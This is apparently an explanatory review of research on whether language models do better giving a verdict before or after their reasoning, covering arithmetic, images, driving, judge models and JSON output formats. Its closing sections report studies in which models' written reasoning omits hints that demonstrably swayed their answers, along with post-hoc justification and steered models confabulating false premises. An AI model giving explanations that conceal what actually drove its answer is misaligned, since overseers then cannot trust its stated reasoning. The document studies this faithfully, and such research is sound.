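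LLaDA's answer became permanent sooner when the formula was easier. The table shows the average step at which this happened, first with the usual method and then with LLaDA forced to fill its blanks from left to right. The last column gives approximate accuracy with the usual method when the answer comes first.

| Formula | Answer fixed, usual method | Answer fixed, left to right | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
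| X + Y + Z | step 10 | step 10 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | step 13 | step 10 | 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | step 63 | step 12 | 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | step 203 | step 13 | 1% |

Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's robustness to the low confidence of hard answers, which makes the procedure delay them until the reasoning is in place. This fits the third formula well, since accuracy there kept rising after the model had found the numbers. But delaying the answer doesn't help when the model can't do the sum. On the hardest formula, LLaDA delayed its answer until step 203 and still got 108 of 109 problems wrong.

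The protection can fail, as it does with the second formula. Finding the numbers and adding or subtracting them seem about equally hard for the model, so there is no clear difference in difficulty to make it leave the answer until later. Accuracy barely improved after step 20. The protection is also weaker when the response is long. With room for 64 tokens, LLaDA's internal predictions contained nearly all the right numbers within 11 steps at every level of difficulty, but with room for 256 this took up to 87 steps.

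That delay also casts some doubt on the explanation. On the easiest problems, LLaDA fixed its answer at around step 10, but its draft list of numbers wasn't right until step 87. Almost all of those answers were correct, so it must have found and added the numbers inside the network without first writing them out. The claim that diffusion models reason before answering, even when asked to answer first, therefore holds at best for the harder problems.

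### What the diffusion comparison isolates

Qwen and LLaDA differ in more than the order in which they fill in text, including their training data and general ability, so it is better to compare LLaDA with itself. Yu and colleagues forced LLaDA to fill its blanks from left to right without changing the network. Giving the answer first then lowered its score by 16.8 points, compared with 11.7 when it could choose the order. Being free to choose the order therefore reduced the loss by about 5 points.

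This is a small part of the difference between LLaDA and Qwen, which lost 62.4 points. Some of the rest may be because Qwen gains far more from written working, and so has more to lose without it. But that doesn't explain why Qwen also did worse than the left-to-right version of LLaDA on verdict-first answers, at 29.4% against 47.2%. LLaDA may have done better because it still predicts the whole response at every step, even when it can only make the leftmost token permanent.

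Results for Dream-7B suggest that training history matters too. Dream is a diffusion model, but its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model. It lost about 46 points on GSM8K, 16 on ReasonOrderQA and 11 on Math500, a set of competition problems. Overall, this puts it between the other two models. Yu and colleagues suggest that it inherited some of its dependence on order, but this remains a guess with only one model of each kind to compare.

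Yeom and colleagues found that diffusion models can also answer early when the reasoning comes first on the page, which is another reason for caution. On competition problems with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA-8B did so in 73.9% of responses. Restricting it to filling the blanks near the left edge raised accuracy by 8.1 points. With room for 1,024 tokens, the model wrote very little after the answer, and the gain shrank to 0.4 points.

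LLaDA's similar scores in the two orders may partly reflect a tendency to answer early in both. Answering later doesn't always improve accuracy, either. Yeom and colleagues varied how far ahead the model could fill, from 1 token to 128, which changed when the answer became permanent but had no clear effect on accuracy.

A model can be robust to order without being the most accurate. Qwen writing its working before its answer was by far the most accurate of these combinations on ReasonOrderQA. A diffusion model has the advantage only when the answer has to come first.

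### Verdicts about documents

Most people who ask a chatbot about a document don't need it to do arithmetic, and the closest test of their case is *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025). It tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five datasets. The tasks included deciding whether a research abstract supports a scientific claim and whether a Wikipedia comment is a personal attack. The models had to give a label and quote the passages that supported it, with either the label or the quotes first.

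GPT-4 did better verdict-first on four of the five datasets. The differences were statistically significant on three:

| Dataset | GPT-4, label first | GPT-4, quotations first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 83.5% | 78.3% |

Gemini showed no significant difference on any dataset. The paper's introduction concludes that order does not matter, which is true of Gemini but contradicts the paper's results for GPT-4.

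Answer order may not explain all of the HealthFC gap. The quotations-first scores leave out responses with no valid quotation, and GPT-4 failed to produce one for 46 of the 300 questions, so the two percentages may cover different questions. Both models also ran with some randomness, and Elbakian and Carton report no repeat runs in the same order.

Still, these results don't show the large benefit that results on arithmetic would suggest. This is probably because the model already has the whole document when it chooses a label, so copying out a sentence first adds no step of inference. A badly chosen sentence could also mislead the model into a wrong verdict. We can conclude little from these results about questions that require a chain of steps, such as working out a date from three separate notices.

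### Images

In several tests on images, models did better when they gave the verdict first. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, showed models photographs of everyday life in the Arab world, each with three plausible statements, only one of which was true. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL chose the wrong statement for 9.2% of 500 images when it gave its reasons first, and for 5.0% when it gave its answer first. The 3-billion-parameter version's error rate fell from 14.2% to 8.2%, so the smaller model answering first made fewer errors than the larger one reasoning first.

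This experiment avoids the noise in Xie's because the models always chose the most probable token. Changing the order changed the larger model's choice on 39 images. Answering first corrected 29 errors, introduced 8, and replaced one wrong statement with another on 2 images. If order made no difference, a split as uneven as 29 to 8 would occur less than once in a thousand tries. Hoque and Hossain saw the same effect in InternVL2, a model from another family. Only 3.2% of its reasons-first responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, and these did not explain the gap.

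Their explanation is that fluent reasoning about a false statement can make the statement seem more believable. The text increasingly describes what such scenes usually contain instead of what is in the picture.

But the direction of the effect on image tasks can differ between models. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. One task was to decide whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each label was scored by F1, which combines how often a model is right when it uses the label with the share of true cases it finds. For contradictions, Qwen scored 79.2 with the reasons first and 52.1 with the answer first, while LLaVA scored 62.4 with the reasons first and 75.6 with the answer first. For the other two labels, neither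 model's scores differed by more than 4 points between the two orders.

An average can conceal an order effect, as it did on a different task from the Winoground benchmark, where the model picks which of two images matches a caption. Qwen's average accuracy was 63.5% with the reasons first and 62.5% with the answer first. But putting the answer first lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 42.5% when the first image was correct, and raised it from 55.5% to 82.5% when the second image was correct. The main effect of asking for the answer first was to give Qwen a strong preference for the second image.

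LLaVA picked the first image almost every time. When the second image was correct, the model chose it in 0.8% of cases in each order. Its answers in the two orders agreed on 98.7% of questions, so high agreement does not guarantee careful reasoning.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on examples that paired the same answer and explanation in both orders. Most of the instability disappeared on the task of comparing a picture with a sentence. Qwen's agreement on contradictions rose from 58.1% to 93.5%, and its F1 scores became 87.4 and 88.4. Both models now did slightly better on all three labels when they gave the answer first. Large differences remained on Winoground, which had only 800 training examples. The result is encouraging for developers who know their task in advance, but training on both orders directly rewards consistency and doesn't show that the explanations have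 become more honest.

Two of the paper's interpretations go further than its evidence. Its abstract describes larger models as a prerequisite for reliable reasons-first answers, but the paper didn't test the effect of size, since both of its models have about 7 billion parameters. The paper also treats disagreement between the orders as a sign that explanations are detached from decisions. The opposite reading is at least as natural, because if writing an explanation first changes the verdict, then the explanation affected the verdict in that order. Some of the difference may also come from formatting, because reasons-first responses more often ignored the options given, for example by declaring that none of them was right.

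### Driving and handling objects

Whether written reasoning helps a model that controls a vehicle or robot depends on how good its perception already is. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model in stages and compared versions that did and did not reason before deciding. The task was to choose a direction in an underground car park from signs and markings. At the earliest stage, reasoning raised the F1 score from 63.7 to 68.9. It lowered the score from 70.4 to 69.1 after general training on driving, and from 73.5 to 72.1 after training on traffic signs.

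Lin and colleagues then put the decision first and the explanation second. A model trained that way scored 74.5, better than both the model that reasoned first and the one that never explained itself. Because these models differed in training as well as in answer order, the researchers also trained one model on an equal mixture of both formats and changed only the prompt. It scored 71.7 when it reasoned first and 74.0 when it decided first, so most of the advantage came from the order the model used when answering.

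A further experiment suggests why. The researchers let the model write its reasoning about the car park, then changed only the directions in it, such as "left" to "right". The score dropped from 72.1 to 16.8, although the unchanged camera image still showed the correct way to go. A model that relies this heavily on its own text will follow any mistake it makes there. Better reasoning did reduce the problem, and the score rose to 73.9 when the text before the decision was shorter and more relevant.

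The pattern partly carried over to a robot arm in simulation. Its success rate on 90 household tasks rose from 62.0% to 67.1% when it reasoned before acting, and to 69.2% when it was trained to act before explaining. The explanations seem to have helped as training material, even though they came too late to guide the action. The robot test didn't include a mixed-format model, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of order.

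### Models that reason out of sight

Nearly all these experiments used models without built-in reasoning. The main exception is Video-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about videos before answering. When Lin and colleagues asked it to answer first, its accuracy rose on all three benchmarks they tried, from 59.2% to 63.0%, from 29.8% to 30.8% and from 51.0% to 55.1%.

Video-R1's test still differs from using a current chatbot, because its new prompt moved the reasoning to after the answer, whereas a chatbot with hidden reasoning reasons first whichever order the user requests. The request affects only the visible answer. Very few order-swap tests cover this arrangement. None of the experiments above tested a leading 2026 model with its hidden reasoning switched on. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* used a 2026 Claude model, but with hidden reasoning switched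 off.

For now there is only an argument about what such a test would find. Let H be the hidden reasoning. A verdict-first answer then gives verdict V with probability p(V | Q, H). An evidence-first answer gives it with probability

Σ p(E | Q, H) × p(V | Q, H, E), summed over every explanation E

If a model's hidden reasoning reaches a clear conclusion, the model should almost always give the same verdict whether the visible answer starts or ends with it. The order could matter more when the model skips its hidden reasoning, stops it too soon, or writes a verdict before reasoning. A test would need to run both orders with hidden reasoning on and off, and repeat each combination to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance.

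Writing out reasons first made the verdict worse on some tasks, such as some of those with images and driving. On these tasks, hidden reasoning could do the same harm even if the visible answer gives the verdict first.

### The size of the effect by task

A positive gap in the table means that the verdict-first answers scored higher. The figures are percentages correct, except in the rows marked F1.

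| Task | Model | Verdict-first | Evidence-first | Gap in points | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic with numbers found in a text | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 91.8 | −62.4 | Yu and colleagues |
| The same, with a diffusion model | LLaDA-8B | 57.3 | 69.0 | −11.7 | Yu and colleagues |
| Spotting that a picture contradicts a sentence (F1) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.1 | 79.2 | −27.1 | Liang and colleagues |
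| The same, with an older model (F1) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.6 | 62.4 | +13.2 | Liang and colleagues |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | Llama 3.1 70B | 76.4 | 82.1 | −5.7 | Xie |
| Logic problems | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5 | 72.4 | +0.1 | Xie |
| Common misconceptions | Llama 3.1 70B | 69.0 | 65.6 | +3.4 | Xie |
| Checking a claim against a research abstract | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 83.3 | +3.7 | Elbakian and Carton |
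| Picking the true statement about a photograph | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.0 | 90.8 | +4.2 | Hoque and Hossain |
| Choosing a direction in a car park (F1) | Driving model trained on both orders | 74.0 | 71.7 | +2.3 | Lin and colleagues |

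## Scores, labels and data fields that come before the reasons

A person reading an answer that opens with "No" and ends by arguing for "Yes" can notice the contradiction, but a program usually extracts only the score or label it needs, so nothing the model writes later can correct the verdict. The output format the program requires also often determines whether the verdict comes before the reasons.

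Putting the verdict first can save money, because the model can stop after a few tokens. It also makes the verdict easier for software to extract, as Liang and colleagues found with models that had no fine-tuning.

### Judge models

Developers often use judge models, language models that score or compare answers, in place of slower and more expensive human raters. *HPSS* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2025) lists three common formats for a judge's output: a rating alone, an explanation followed by a rating, and a rating followed by an explanation. The paper treats format as one of eight choices in writing a judge's prompt, which together allow 12,960 combinations.

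Chiang and Lee compared all three formats in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023). They had ChatGPT rate summaries and chatbot replies on four qualities each, such as coherence, and measured how closely its ratings correlated with human ratings. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. The table shows the average correlation across the four qualities.

| Format | Summaries | Chatbot replies |
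| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Rating, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Analysing first gave the higher correlation on seven of the eight qualities, but Chiang and Lee did not find either order significantly better. Surprisingly, nearly three quarters of the improvement over a bare rating appeared even when the explanation came after the rating, too late to influence it. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model that has to explain its rating picks one that is easier to explain. Whatever the reason, asking for an explanation changed the ratings, so a study that compares answers with and without reasons can't isolate the effect of order.

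*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) tested the effect of order more directly, by swapping the "score" and "reasons" fields in the requested output. Four GPT models rated 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). One version of GPT-4 gave an average score of 3.26 with the score first and 5.34 with the reasons first. It gave 3.13 when asked for the score alone, so asking for reasons made little difference to this model unless they came first. A later version of GPT-4 gave nearly the same average in both orders, 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

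Chen and colleagues suggest that giving reasons first may help a model follow the task's requirements. One result offers some support: on the only set of dialogues they checked, the gap between the two orders shrank when they removed special rules from the prompt, such as an instruction to prioritize the number of problems over their impact. A model that has already listed the problems can count them, which may make that instruction easier to follow. But they had no human ratings to compare with, so their results don't show which order was more accurate.

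*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as its judge, which agreed more with human annotators when the prompt asked for the score before the explanation. The change also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10, which adds up over hundreds of thousands of examples. Ten tokens are too few for a real explanation, so the software presumably stopped the model after it gave the score.

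Two other studies removed the reasons instead of moving them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) normally had its judges explain before choosing between two answers. It then banned the explanation and measured whether each judge's preferences stayed the same when the answers swapped order and whether they formed a coherent ranking. Judges generally became less consistent when the answers differed clearly in quality. When the answers were close, weaker judges lost the most consistency (Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent), while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. These tests don't measure accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

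*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that six open models that can judge material with images were more lenient towards wrong answers when they reasoned before giving a verdict. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated wrong answers at 0.555 on average when they gave a verdict directly and 0.619 when they reasoned first.

Some AI judges still output a label before a reason. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one whose developers refine its instructions partly by comparing its reasons with those of human raters. If the judge writes the label first, a close match between its reason and a human's would not show that it reached the label for that reason.

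A stricter design puts the evidence first. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a judge collects short notes with passages from the source, and the software then locks the notes so they can't be edited. The judge assigns scores using only those notes, and the scores determine the final ranking.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

Software can also get a verdict from a judge model without letting it write anything. Just before a model writes its first token, it computes a number called a logit for every possible token, which determines how probable each token is. If the permitted verdicts are "X" and "Y", the software can compare their logits and record the verdict with the higher one. This produces a verdict even if the model was about to write something else.

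In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested how much this matters by showing five small judge models pairs of answers in both orders and asking for exactly one character. On a set of 620 pairs, mostly on technical questions, the three Qwen3 models would have opened with something other than a verdict in at least one order on 12%, 34% and 49% of pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was under 3%.

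These rates depend heavily on the prompt and the task. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 49% to 32% when the researchers changed the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2. It was zero on a different benchmark with simpler questions. A developer therefore has to measure the rate for each combination of model, prompt and task.

Villuri and colleagues pooled 924 pairs of answers on which a Qwen3 judge had not committed to a verdict at the first token. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and counted a flip when it chose the same position both times, and so a different answer. When they forced a verdict at the first token, it flipped on 89.7% of the pairs, and in 827 of those 829 flips the judge chose the first position. When the judge could write out its response, its final verdict flipped on 47.5% of the pairs.

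Yet the choice of method changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten conditions tested, and by 6.7 points at most. This is possible because a judge that can't tell which answer is better can flip less often without becoming more accurate. If it always picks the first answer, it flips on every pair and is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy is 50%. If it tosses a coin each time, its accuracy is still 50% on average, but it flips on only about half the pairs. The undecided Qwen3 judges were close to chance under both methods. Forcing an early verdict made them behave like the judge that always picks the first answer, while letting them write first made them look more like the coin-tosser.

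The method therefore misleads an auditor more than a user. An auditor measuring position bias would find that Qwen3-8B flipped on 73% of pairs, compared with 51% if the model could write a response whenever it hadn't opened with a verdict, so much of the apparent bias would come from the method. A user who only wants to know which answer is better loses little accuracy.

However, the user is safe only if the order of the answers is balanced. A user who always put a new system's answers first would count nearly all undecided pairs as wins for it.

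Even when a judge opens with a letter, it may end up choosing the other one. Villuri and colleagues checked 300 such pairs for each of four judges. Among those with a clear final verdict, Qwen3-4B reversed itself on 5.5%, Phi-3.5-mini on 5.4%, Qwen3-8B on 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B on none. A typical reversal opened with "X" and then concluded that response Y was better. Software that read only the first letter would still record the original choice.

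The main evidence is narrow. All five judges have at most 8 billion parameters, the team switched off Qwen3's hidden reasoning, and the other two families had too few undecided pairs to test the effect.

A model may also have the relevant information and still produce the wrong verdict token. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on comparisons designed so that the worse answer looked better. The verdicts, read from the logits, matched human labels 45.6% of the time. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activity reached 84.6%.

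Some of that accuracy could come from answer length, because always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. With length and eight other surface features removed, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% with shuffled labels. So the networks held useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. But the classifier learned from human labels, and the result doesn't show that writing out reasons would have made the verdicts reflect that information.

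### Where the answer field goes

Many programs ask for output in JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A schema lists the fields and what each may contain. For the question about the Ellerby footbridge, a schema with the answer first might contain:

```json
{"properties": {
  "answer": {"enum": ["Yes", "No"]},
  "reason": {"type": "string"}
}}
```

With the answer last, it would contain:

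```json
{"properties": {
  "reason": {"type": "string"},
  "answer": {"enum": ["Yes", "No"]}
}}
```

The order of the fields makes a considerable difference when a left-to-right model fills them in as listed, although a program that looks up fields by name can use either order.

| Step | Answer field first | Answer field last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opens the answer field | Opens the reason field |
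| 2 | Writes "Yes" or "No" from the question and documents alone | Writes that the bridge reopened on 2 March 2019 and has not closed since |
| 3 | Opens the reason field | Opens the answer field |
| 4 | Writes reasons that follow the chosen answer | Writes "Yes" or "No" with the dates already in the text |

Some software enforces the schema through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. The software sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero and rescales the rest, as *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes. Suppose that at step 2 of the answer-first version the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "The", as the start of a sentence about the dates, 0.06 to "No" and 0.04 to "Yes". The software blocks "The", which leaves "No" with 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 60% and "Yes" with 40%. Without the constraint, the model would most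 likely have started with the dates, but the format makes it answer immediately and slightly favors "No", the wrong answer.

### The dispute over format restrictions

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether formats like JSON make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) tested JSON, XML and YAML. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), it found significant losses in reasoning, with larger losses under stricter formats. Yuan and colleagues challenged such findings in 2026. Fan reports that they used causal inference and found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, so other differences between the prompts may explain some of the earlier losses.

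A required format can do harm in three ways. It can put the answer before the reasoning, leave too little room for reasoning, or make the model attend to syntax while it reasons. An experiment that compares JSON with free text may change all three at once.

Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The six open models averaged 61.5% on the reasoning tasks in free text. Asking for a format lowered this to 57.3%, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it to 55.7%, so most of the loss came from the request. Their sample formats put a reasoning field before the answer field, so answering before reasoning is not a good explanation for the loss.

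Lack of room is a more plausible explanation for the lost accuracy. The formatted responses were shorter than the free-text ones in 71% of cases, and the models were most likely to lose a correct answer when the format made the response much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, but Lee and colleagues also tried letting the model answer in free text and then asking it to reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

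Some models did better with two calls than with free text alone, so the second call may have corrected some answers or made them easier to score, as well as removing the burden of formatting.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing on average when asked for a format that wasn't enforced. But with an enforced XML format, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points, and the model sometimes filled the answer field with a promise to solve the problem instead of a solution.

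### Order, room and syntax

Fan's experiments do more to separate the three causes. The main test used 100 difficult competition problems and JSON schemas of increasing complexity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Requested output | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free text with reasoning | 56.3 | 59.0 | 86.0 |
| JSON, answer only | 17.0 | 53.7 | 89.7 |
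| JSON, one reasoning field | 58.7 | 58.3 | 90.3 |
| JSON, structured steps | 54.3 | 47.1 | 86.0 |
| JSON, long nested schema | 42.3 | 36.3 | 55.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy collapsed when the schema had only an answer field, and adding a reasoning field restored it completely. Both versions were JSON, so the syntax alone can't explain the drop. Fan attributes it to the answer-only schema suppressing reasoning, but this doesn't fit the other two models, which lost little or no accuracy. Those models may have written their working outside the JSON, since the prompt asked for the schema but no decoder enforced it.

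Forced function calling had a larger effect. In function calling, a model fills in the inputs to a program, and the forced version requires it to do so immediately. GPT-4o mini got 60% of the problems right in free text and 10% under forced function calling, where it wrote no reasoning before the call. When the call was optional, it used the function on 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. The drop to 10% came mostly from the lack of reasoning rather than from the JSON format, since a setting that required valid JSON but no particular schema gave 51%, which was not significantly different from free text.

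Claude Haiku's lower score with the long schema was also mostly due to the token limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Haiku ran out of space on 49% of the problems and scored 52.5%. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%, compared with 88.7% in free text. Fan had attributed much of the original loss to reasoning and formatting at the same time, because a prompt asking for the same detail in ordinary prose had scored 80.7%. The JSON version scored higher than that once it had enough tokens.

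GPT-4o mini's results are the best evidence that having to produce structured syntax lowers a model's score. The model never ran out of tokens under the long schema, and raising the token limit only moved its score from 34% to 36%. With an equally detailed prose prompt, it scored 53.7%. Since both prompts asked for the same working, the structure seems to have lowered its score by about 19 points. Letting it reason freely and format the result afterwards recovered most of the loss.

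Stronger models may have enough spare capacity, but the evidence is less settled than Fan's conclusion suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with both free text and the long JSON schema, but only 60% and 63% with the long schema in a later check. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's servers because the other conditions stayed stable. On a harder set of competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7's score dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. That difference of 7 problems out of 133 could be chance, and the JSON score rose to 94.7% with hidden reasoning switched on.

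A required reasoning field can also improve accuracy. On logic puzzles, Lee and colleagues found that Nemotron 3 Nano often began its free-text answers by filling in a table before it had worked through the clues, and early mistakes in the table led to others. Asking for JSON with a reasoning field made the model work through the clues in sequence, and accuracy rose by about 8 points. OLMo 3.1 32B guessed without any reasoning in 16% of its free-text answers, and a required reasoning field prevented this too.

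None of these results isolates the effect of field order on accuracy. Neither Fan nor Lee and colleagues swapped the answer and reasoning fields while keeping everything else the same. Chen and colleagues did swap them, but had no correct scores to compare the results with. The large order effect in arithmetic makes an answer-first schema a poor choice for calculations. The mixed results from judge models don't clearly show which order is better for labels that need little working.

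## Post-hoc justification: whether the explanation helped to produce the verdict

Putting the reason field before the answer field lets a left-to-right model use its reasons when it picks the answer, but it may not use them. The model may already lean so strongly towards one answer that it writes whatever reasons fit, in which case the order of the fields doesn't change the answer.

### A causal definition

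An explanation helped to produce its verdict, and is not just a post-hoc justification, if different reasoning would have led to a different verdict. "Reasoning" can mean the written text or the considerations that the text reports, and these need separate tests.

One can test whether the text of an explanation affects the verdict V by keeping the question Q fixed, replacing the explanation E with a different one, E′, and comparing p(V | Q, E) with p(V | Q, E′). This works only if the explanation comes before the verdict.

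A tester can check whether the reasons in an explanation influenced the verdict by changing the facts, for example by moving the Ellerby footbridge's reopening from March to August in the engineer's report. If the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", the date helped to determine the verdict, and an explanation that cites it gives a real reason, even if the model wrote the explanation afterwards. If the model still answers "Yes", the date probably played no part. The text of a verdict-first explanation always comes too late to influence the verdict, but the explanation is a post-hoc justification only if the reasons it gives played no part either.

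Evidence-first text can fail the same test. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the reasoning a model writes before its answer didn't necessarily cause that answer.

Whether an explanation helped to produce the verdict doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right. A model can justify a right verdict after the fact, and it can reach a wrong one through the reasoning it gives, for example when that reasoning relies on a misread date.

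Post-hoc justification is also different from self-contradiction, since reasons written to fit a verdict will usually agree with it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates post-hoc reasoning from reasoning with gaps or contradictions, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), models had to count items, and in 434 of 697 wrong responses the final number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of those responses confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began, which looks like post-hoc justification. Others contradicted their own answer or stopped before finishing.

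A post-hoc explanation would be deceitful only if it were meant to make the reader believe something false. A model that has learned to write plausible reasons after "Yes" may contain no record of what produced the "Yes", so it may have no true explanation to conceal.

### Shortening and corrupting the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues ran the early tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had the model reason step by step, then cut its reasoning off after each sentence and asked it for an answer based on what remained. If the answer after one sentence matched the answer after the full reasoning, the model didn't need the other sentences to reach it.

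They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population owns a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The altered sentence clearly affected the result.

In the table, the last two columns give roughly the average share of altered versions that led to a different answer.

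| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

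The model relied on its written reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. Relying on the reasoning did not always help much, since on the logic problems it often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks, plausibly because they could answer more of the questions without it.

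If a model gives the same answer when its reasoning is cut short, that is only weak evidence that its explanation was unfaithful. The model could have reached the answer without the rest of the reasoning, but it may still have used the rest when it was there. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave the same answer with and without reasoning mostly where they held a strong belief beforehand, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common where the belief was weak.

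In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that biased models towards a particular answer, and the models changed their answers without mentioning those features in their explanations. Anthropic later used the same design on reasoning models, giving them hints and checking whether they mentioned using them. According to Jo's summary of that work, the models mentioned hints they had demonstrably used only 25% to 39% of the time. The written reasoning in these tests may well have affected the answer, but it was incomplete because it left out the biasing feature or hint, which also affected the answer.

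### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Edits show how a model responds to altered text, which it may treat differently from text it wrote itself. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, March 2026) instead examined the network's internal state before it had written any reasoning.

They used five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes/no question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". At the final colon, the network's internal state is a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these for 500 training questions, let the model reason and answer, and then averaged the activations separately for the questions that ended in "yes" and in "no". The probe is the difference between the two averages:

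w = (average for "yes") − (average for "no")

For a new question, they measured how closely the activations at the colon pointed in the direction w. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Cox and colleagues also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and replaced the reasoning with either dots or similar reasoning that implied the wrong answer. The figures below are averages over the five models.

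| Task | AUC of the probe | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.910 | +9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

For questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, the model's final answer could be predicted almost perfectly before it wrote anything, and the reasoning improved accuracy little. We would expect this pattern if the reasoning were post-hoc. Answers to logical deduction questions were much harder to predict in advance, which suggests that the models worked out more of the answer while writing.

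But an answer that a probe could predict before the model wrote its reasoning was not always fixed. On anachronisms, misleading reasoning overturned about two thirds of the answers. On sport, the probe for Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.956, yet replacing that model's reasoning with dots changed 52% of its correct answers. Some of those changes may be side effects of putting a row of dots in the prompt, which is unusual input. Still, the probe predicted answers that apparently depended on text the model had not yet written.

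### Steering the answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model generated, pushing some answers towards "yes" and others towards "no". This flipped answers more often than equally strong pushes in a random direction at right angles to w, and the difference was clearest in the largest model of each family. Random pushes also flipped some answers, and the strongest flipped up to about half, as guessing would.

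The explanations changed along with the answers. Without steering, the model stated a true premise and rejected a claim that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the claim. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, where the model invents a false premise that supports the answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were still true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, one steered model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

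Those two patterns are the most informative, but they may not be the most common. To check their judge model, the researchers classified a random sample of 200 flipped answers a second time. The original labels for that sample included 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 108 answers in which both the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow. So more than half of the sample looks more like damaged reasoning than a coherent defence of a chosen answer.

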